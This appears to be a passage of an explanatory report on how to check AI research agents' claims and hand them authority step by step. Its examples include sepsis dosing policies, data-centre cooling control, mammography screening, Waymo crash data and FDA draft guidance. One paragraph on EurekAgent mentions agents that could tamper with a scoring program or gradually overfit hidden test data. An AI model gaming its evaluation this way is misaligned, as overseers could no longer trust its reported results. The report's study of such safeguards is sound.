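### Whether agents learn from experiments

Researchers who asked the third gate's question about real biological data have reached different answers. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had agents choose which genes to switch off in cells, over five rounds of 128 genes. Some agents received the true results, while others received results randomly reassigned among the genes. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled results in one dataset, and 78.8 and 79.4 in another. Their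 success apparently came from the model's prior knowledge.

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their agents looked for genes that affect how cells look under a microscope, and could test 1,000 of about 8,000 genes in ten rounds.

| What the agent received | Average number of relevant genes found |
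|---|---|
| Nothing, with genes chosen at random | 11.0 |
| No results | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | 18.4 |
| True results | 29.3 |
| True results with more detail, and a running list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

The best version found about 50% more genes than the agent without results. With the older Sonnet 4.5, true results raised the average only from 20.1 to 21.8, which could be chance. That model often proposed genes that weren't in the library, so the software replaced many of its choices with random ones. An agent can't benefit from feedback if it can't carry out its plan, and this may partly explain the earlier finding.

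Agents given shuffled results did slightly worse than agents given none, perhaps because the false results misled them. A comparison with shuffled feedback may therefore exaggerate the value of true feedback, so the protocol's neutral message is a fairer control.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) supports the newer finding. Feedback improved the performance of models from every family tested, but a smaller specialised system, trained to learn from experimental results, gained much more. Zeng and Luo, by contrast, detected no benefit from repeated feedback over a single recommendation at the start. A team therefore can't assume that an agent is learning from its experiments just because it runs ten rounds of them, and should compare it with one that plans every experiment in advance.

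### Trying to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak argue that agents should spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. When an agent writes software, each run of the program can expose a mistake and rule out a wrong version, but reanalysing a fixed dataset mostly produces more explanations that fit the same data. Ruling out any of those explanations requires new experiments whose results would differ depending on which one is correct.

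To show how easily agents produce such stories, they gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The first agent reported that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

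The two results are more consistent than they look. In the same units, the second agent's interval runs from a 0.05-point decrease to a 0.06-point increase, which includes the first agent's estimate. Both effects are tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. If the researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of 50 nanomoles must lower the score by at least one point to matter, they would have rejected the claim under either analysis.

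A good attempt to refute a finding starts from a rival explanation. Illness, for example, may keep people indoors, which lowers their vitamin D, and may also make them depressed. Giving vitamin D to randomly chosen people should improve their mood if vitamin D itself matters, but won't if illness explains the link between low vitamin D and depression. A trial can therefore distinguish the two explanations, which a third analysis of the survey probably can't do.

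Fa and Culjak want every claim made with an agent's help to come with the best attempt to refute it, and they want journals to let reviewers' agents attack the analysis. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce a refutation just as easily.

Because checks are so easy to run, they can also easily produce false refutations. If a true claim faces 20 independent checks and has a 5% chance of failing each one, it will fail at least one about 64% of the time. An agent told to find nothing can also choose an analysis with too little data to detect the effect. The team should therefore register which checks count and how large an effect each could detect.

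Another option is to combine the checks into one measure of evidence. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, a system in which agents derive predictions from a hypothesis and test them one after another. POPPER converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. One conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5 and one of 0.04 into 2.5.

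The team then multiplies the e-values. After these two tests the product is 12.5. If a third test gives a p-value of 0.5, its e-value is 0.7 and the product falls to 8.8. A fourth test with a p-value of 0.04 raises it to 22. If the team accepts a claim only when the product reaches 20, at most 5% of false claims will pass, even if the team checks the product after every test and stops whenever it likes. As with the LORD error budget, this holds only if each p-value is valid given the earlier tests.

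According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates and took much less time. But it works only with existing databases, so a flaw in data collection could affect several of its tests.

### Cheap signals for the search, a protected test for the verdict

An agent needs frequent feedback to make progress, but a confirmatory test works only if the agent doesn't learn from it. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a solution from fuzz testing, which finds bugs in software by running it on thousands of altered inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so the fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reached, and alters the inputs that reached something new. This record, called coverage, guides the search, but a separate detector decides whether there is a bug.

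He and colleagues want research agents to have a similar division. An easily obtained signal, such as whether an experiment ruled out an explanation, would guide the next experiment. A protected test, such as a replication or a physical measurement, would determine whether the final claim is true.

They looked for suitable signals in 31 old runs of agents that had to discover the laws of simulated physical worlds. One agent had submitted a law that didn't fit its own data. Another had submitted a law that fitted all its data but was wrong, because the agent had experimented only under mild conditions, where the right and wrong laws give the same predictions.

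Researchers showed an agent two readings after each experiment: how badly its current law fitted the data, and which conditions it had already tried. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, an agent without these readings tried twelve laws, and none came within 20 times the noise level. The agent with the readings also got stuck, but then tested whether the particles differed from one another. Its final law came within about twice the noise level and correctly identified the three kinds. On a test that neither agent could see, the explanation from the agent without the readings scored 0.4 out of 1, and the other agent's scored 1.0.

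This is one pair of runs, and He and colleagues present it only as proof that the approach can work. They say the proposal fails if no cheap signal predicts the result of the protected test, if a guided search confirms no more discoveries than repeated guessing for the same money, or if the protected test doesn't reduce false discoveries.

*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents can't read or change the scoring program but can submit solutions and see their official scores. This prevents tampering, and it is enough for a problem like packing circles into a square, where the score is exact and a high one can't be luck. With noisy data, the agent would gradually fit its solutions to the hidden test data, so the team would need another set of data for the final evaluation.

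### Confirming thousands of claims

Agents can produce claims far faster than anyone can confirm them, but the team doesn't have to give every claim the same test. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 claims, of which 250 are true, and a laboratory test costs $2,000. Testing every claim in the laboratory would cost $10 million.

The team could first test every claim on sealed data, with a strict threshold that detects 80% of the true claims and passes 1% of the false ones. About 200 true claims and 48 false ones would remain, and testing those in the laboratory would cost about $500,000. If the laboratory test detects 80% of true claims and passes 5% of false ones, the team would be left with 160 true claims and two false ones. The first stage saves money but loses 50 true claims.

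One sealed dataset can be used to test all 5,000 claims if the agent fixes every claim before anyone opens the data. If claims keep arriving and the agent learns from earlier verdicts, the team needs fresh data and a running limit on errors. In Sargsyan's simulation, one method of setting that limit, LORD, kept out nearly all false findings but cut the share of true effects detected from 64% to 29%. Statisticians are still developing such methods. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) uses e-values to control errors in an endless stream of hypotheses.

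Physical tests are harder to speed up. Cutts and colleagues call laboratory validation the main bottleneck in biological discovery. Their agents worked from pooled measurements of DNA designs instead of testing each design separately. Many experiments can't be pooled, and some take years. If a laboratory can test only 250 claims a year, an agent that makes 50,000 claims instead of 5,000 helps only if the best 250 are more likely to be true. Fa and Culjak would treat the rest as hypotheses until somebody tests them.

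## Giving agents more authority where mistakes can hurt people

Even when a result has been confirmed, a hospital can't assume that an agent can safely act on it. A Go program learns from its losing moves, but a hospital can't let an agent learn which doses are harmful by trying them on patients. The team has to estimate the effects of the agent's decisions before anyone follows them, then give the agent more control in small steps.

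### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Off-policy evaluation uses records of what people did under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

Suppose doctors treated 100 similar patients, giving drug A to 80 chosen at random and drug B to the other 20. Of the 20 on drug B, 15 survived. A new policy would give everyone drug B. To estimate the survival rate under that policy, we count each patient on drug B five times, because only a fifth of the patients received it, and leave out those on drug A. The estimate is 5 × 15/100, or 75%.

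When each patient's treatment involves several decisions, the weights multiply:

weight = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)

estimated result = (1/n) × sum of (weight × outcome) over all n patients

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a with a patient in state s, μ(a|s) is the probability that the doctors took it, and T is the number of decisions. This method, called importance weighting, gives an estimate that is right on average if the probabilities are right and the doctors sometimes took each action the new policy might take in each state.

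In practice, the method fails when there are many decisions. A fixed policy always makes the same choice in the same state, so any record that departs from it even once gets a weight of zero. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million follows it throughout, and that record gets a weight of about a million.

With 100,000 records, there is a 9% chance that at least one follows the policy. If none does, the estimated survival rate is 0%. If exactly one does and that patient survived, the estimate is 1,049%. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but with only one matching patient, it can only be 0% or 100%.

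| Agreement at each step | Share of records that follow the policy for 20 steps | Expected number among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 80 |
| 90% | 12% | 12,200 |
| 95% | 36% | 35,800 |

Weights can be very unequal even when few of them are zero. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how much information remains. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 100 records provide about as much information as four equally weighted ones.

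Doubly robust estimators reduce the problem by adding a model that predicts outcomes. They apply the weights only to the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes, much as AIVAT removes predictable luck from poker results. The estimate is right on average if either the doctors' probabilities or the predictions are right. But if no doctor ever did what the new policy recommends, the estimate depends entirely on the model's predictions.

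None of these methods can correct for something that influenced the doctors but isn't in the records, such as how close to death a patient looked.

Old records are much more useful for evaluating a change to one decision than for evaluating a completely new course of treatment. If a new policy follows doctors' usual practice except at one decision, where they agree with it half the time, about half of the records are informative.

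### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a whole course of treatment from records concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published a system called the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. They built it as follows:

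1. They took the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and divided each into four-hour periods.
2. They used 48 measurements, such as blood pressure, to sort the patients' conditions into 750 states.
3. They defined 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
4. They gave the program a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward.
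5. They repeated this 500 times and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit on patients left out of the training.

They then tested the policy on about 79,000 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They reported that its choices were on average more valuable than the doctors', and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

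Testing on data from other hospitals guarded against overfitting to the first one, but the evidence still came from off-policy evaluation. Each record covered up to three days, or about 18 decisions, with 25 possible actions at each decision, so few records can match a policy throughout.

The pattern in mortality is also weaker evidence than it seems. The sickest patients often need very high doses and often die anyway. A rule that recommended a moderate dose for everyone would therefore differ most from the doses given to many of the patients who died, so it would score well on this measure without being useful.

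Russell Jeter and colleagues challenged the claim in 2019. They examined the AI Clinician's treatment recommendations for individual patients and argued that some made little clinical sense. A good average estimate can hide such recommendations, especially if few doctors ever tried anything similar.

That same year, Omer Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, published guidelines for this kind of work. They told readers to ask whether the program had seen all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate really depended on, and whether the policy would behave as intended with future patients. Gottesman's group had earlier trained a similar policy on records from the same hospital, and the policy recommended little treatment for some of the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the program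 had hardly any examples of what happens without treatment.

In 2022, Paul Festor and colleagues defined four kinds of dangerous dosing and found that the AI Clinician recommended three of them less often than doctors had prescribed them. They then retrained it with penalties for unsafe doses. In 2023, Myura Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe for patients described on a computer. Seeing the AI's advice changed the doctors' doses considerably, but adding a simple explanation made little difference. Neither study shows whether real patients live longer when doctors follow the advice. A randomised trial would be needed to show that.

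Researchers have tested a learned treatment policy on patients with diabetes, where glucose readings show the effect of a dose within hours. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues tested an insulin-dosing system on 16 people in hospital, with doctors supervising. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The study shows that a larger trial is feasible, but with so few patients and no comparison group, it can't show whether the system doses better than doctors.

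### Four stages of authority

A hospital that wants to use a dosing agent can expand its authority in four stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the team must show first | What should trigger a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Make recommendations on live cases, which only the researchers see | The agent does well on old records from other hospitals | Data arrive late or incomplete, or the agent does much worse than on the old records |
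| Advice | Show its recommendations to doctors | Specialists who review the silent recommendations find dangerous ones rarer than an agreed limit | Doctors follow a dangerous recommendation, or start ignoring most of them |
| Action with approval | Prepare an order that takes effect only if a doctor approves it | In a randomised trial, patients do at least as well with the advice as without it | Doctors approve planted errors, or more patients than expected come to harm |
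| Limited independent action | Act alone within fixed limits | Enough orders have passed without a dangerous error, and drills show that staff can take over | The agent breaks a limit, its model changes, or it meets a kind of patient missing from the tests |

The agreed limit on the agent's rate of dangerous errors should depend on how much harm a wrong action does compared with the benefit of a right one. Showing that the agent meets this limit takes many cases. Even 3,000 recommendations without a dangerous one show only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

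Silent running reveals practical faults, such as a laboratory result that reaches the agent six hours after it was needed. But patients still receive the treatment their doctors chose, so nobody sees what the agent's treatment would have done. The table therefore requires a trial before the third stage. The trial should compare doctors who see the advice with doctors who don't, because doctors may ignore good advice or trust bad advice.

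Approval by a doctor protects patients only if the doctor notices errors. Suppose one in 200 of an agent's orders is dangerous and doctors catch 90% of those, so one order in 2,000 is dangerous and reaches a patient. The agent then improves until only one order in 1,000 is dangerous. If doctors get used to approving orders and catch only 30% of the dangerous ones, about one order in 1,430 is dangerous and reaches a patient. Patients are at greater risk, even though the agent makes a fifth as many dangerous errors. Planting harmless test errors among the orders, and cancelling them before they take effect, shows how closely doctors are checking.

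The team should set numerical triggers before it starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. For example, if staff normally have to reverse two orders in 1,000, about one in 220 batches of 1,000 orders will have seven or more reversals by chance. Seven is a reasonable trigger for returning the agent to an advisory role. But if the true rate doubles to four in 1,000, a batch has only an 11% chance of reaching seven, so the team should also track the total over many batches. If the agent may have caused even one death, the team should stop it immediately while people investigate.

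When an agent's underlying model is replaced with a new version, the agent should go back to silent running, even if the new version scores higher on general benchmarks, because the earlier evidence is about the old version. The agent can regain authority faster if its recommendations on past cases rarely differ from those it made with the old version, and specialists can concentrate on the cases where they do.

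### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google's data centres made this kind of move with their cooling systems. In 2016, DeepMind announced that its neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that point the system gave recommendations and operators carried them out, which took a lot of their time. In 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that the system was adjusting the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it worked as follows:

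1. The system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
2. It discarded actions whose effects it was too unsure about, and any that would break the operators' safety limits.
3. It sent the best remaining action to the data centre.
4. The local control system checked the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

The local system returned to its ordinary rules if the connection failed or if operators turned off the AI control, which they could do at any time. The operators set narrower limits than the equipment required, giving up some savings for safety. Savings were about 12% when the system took over and rose to about 30% within months as it collected more data. DeepMind later tested a related system with the equipment maker Trane in two other facilities, where it saved about 9% and 13%.

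The operators' earlier experience with the agent's advice helped them decide which limits to set. Cooling also suits independent control because temperatures respond within minutes and the old rules can correct a bad action before it damages the servers. But an insulin dose can't be withdrawn once a patient has received it, so a hospital's limits would have to include the largest single dose, the largest change from the previous dose and the shortest time between doses. The agent should also stop whenever the glucose monitor stops working.

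### Mammography in Sweden

Breast-cancer screening has the kind of large randomised trial that the AI Clinician lacks. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a trial there with about 106,000 women. For half the women, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the low-scoring mammograms, two read those with the highest scores, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. The system therefore determined how much attention a mammogram received, but radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back.

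| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group did not have more false alarms, and earlier trial results showed 44% fewer readings. The researchers had published a safety analysis after the first 80,000 women, before they could know the rate of cancers between screenings.

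The higher detection rate is good evidence that the system helped radiologists find more cancers. It doesn't prove that women benefit, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better measure, since they include many that the radiologists missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was only 11 cancers and wasn't statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

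The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. A hospital with too few radiologists can therefore justify using the system even if the 12% decrease was due to chance. Confirming a decrease of that size would take about 570,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as the trial had.

### Driverless cars

Deaths on the road are so rare that even a car much worse than a human driver would usually finish a test drive without killing anyone. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their result that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate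 was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That is the most favourable case. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, and at the human rate those would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars were safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

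Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has since collected much of this evidence on public roads. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. The table compares its crash counts with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

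| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Someone was injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them. It needed far fewer miles than RAND's larger figures because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference between Waymo's rate and human drivers' is large. Human drivers in these areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would suggest a lower rate. But the figures don't establish how much Waymo reduces deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the full distance Waymo drove, too few for a useful comparison.

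Waymo produced the comparison itself, though it publishes the data and peer-reviewed papers describe the method. The human figures come from police records, and Waymo raises the figure for crashes with any injury to account for unreported ones. It doesn't do this for serious crashes, so human drivers probably look slightly safer than they are. Waymo also adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, but not for time of day. The human group includes drunk and tired drivers, so the result doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also doesn't cover snow or human driving on freeways.

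Other evidence supports this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less common than for human drivers, and 90% less common than for drivers of the newest cars. Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher whom Waymo (2026) quotes, says the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

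The size of the benefit varies by city and type of crash. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Across all areas, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that intersection crashes also fell the most in an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. A company entering a city with different roads or weather should therefore measure the benefit again there.

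### What research agents can borrow

The mammography system and Waymo's driver each repeat one kind of task, so their results over a hundred thousand mammograms or a million miles are good evidence of how they will do on the next ones. But a research agent may plan a different experiment every day, and its safe record with enzymes is weak evidence that its first experiment with a toxic gas will be safe.

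The evaluation methods do carry over. Both groups compared their system with human performance under similar conditions and counted harm to people instead of relying on a benchmark score. One group also limited its system by leaving the diagnosis to radiologists, and the other by restricting where its cars drive. Waymo reviews safety before each release, and a laboratory team can similarly require each new version of an agent to pass fixed tests before it controls any equipment.

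A laboratory can also separate the tasks an agent repeats often from those it doesn't. Diluting samples, checking controls and deciding whether to discard a plate happen thousands of times, so the team can measure the agent's error rates and let it do these tasks alone. Choosing a new chemical reaction or a first dose for volunteers should still need approval, because the team has no comparable record of how well the agent makes those choices.

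### The FDA's framework for drug decisions

In the United States, a company that uses AI to produce evidence about a drug has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the evidence is credible. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question that the AI model will help answer.
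2. Define its context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model is credible enough.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The guidance gives two invented examples.

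| | Drug A, in a clinical trial | Drug B, in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Influence of the model | High, because it alone decides | Low, because staff also measure a sample from each batch |
| Consequence of an error | High, because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction at home | High, because patients could get the wrong dose |
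| Risk | High | Medium |

If a model isn't credible enough, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the model or give up that use. For Drug A, it could send participants home only when a doctor independently agrees with the model. That lowers the model's influence in the same way as moving an agent from acting on its own back to giving advice.

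However, a second check reduces the risk only from errors it can catch. Suppose the model misses ten underfilled vials in a batch of 10,000, and staff measure 50 vials from the batch. They have only about a 5% chance of finding at least one of the underfilled vials. Staff would quickly discover if the camera misjudged every vial, but measuring so few offers little protection against rare errors.

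The guidance recommends testing a model on data independent of the data used to develop it. When a person works with the model, it recommends evaluating the two together. Manufacturers should also monitor a model in use and decide in advance what will trigger retesting. The guidance sets stricter requirements for riskier uses but gives no numerical threshold, so companies have to agree on one with the agency. It does not cover drug discovery, so it applies to an agent that analyses the later clinical trial for the FDA but not to one that picks compounds for the antibiotic screen.

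The framework isn't binding. The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* calls it a draft, and *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* (Henderson, 2026) says it was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. The agency's experience with AI includes over 500 submissions that involved it between 2016 and 2023. In January 2026, the FDA also published *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, a set of ten nonbinding principles it wrote with the European Medicines Agency.

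Staff changes at the FDA have made the next step harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had left by July. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. In November, the FDA still listed a regulatory framework among its key priorities, though it now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

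The maker of a medical device can agree with the FDA in advance on certain updates to its AI software and how it will test them, then make those updates without a new submission each time. Henderson points out that no equivalent arrangement exists for drugs. This gap matters particularly for agents because their models change often. A company whose agent supports a drug application should therefore keep the exact version it tested and expect to repeat some tests if it switches to another.
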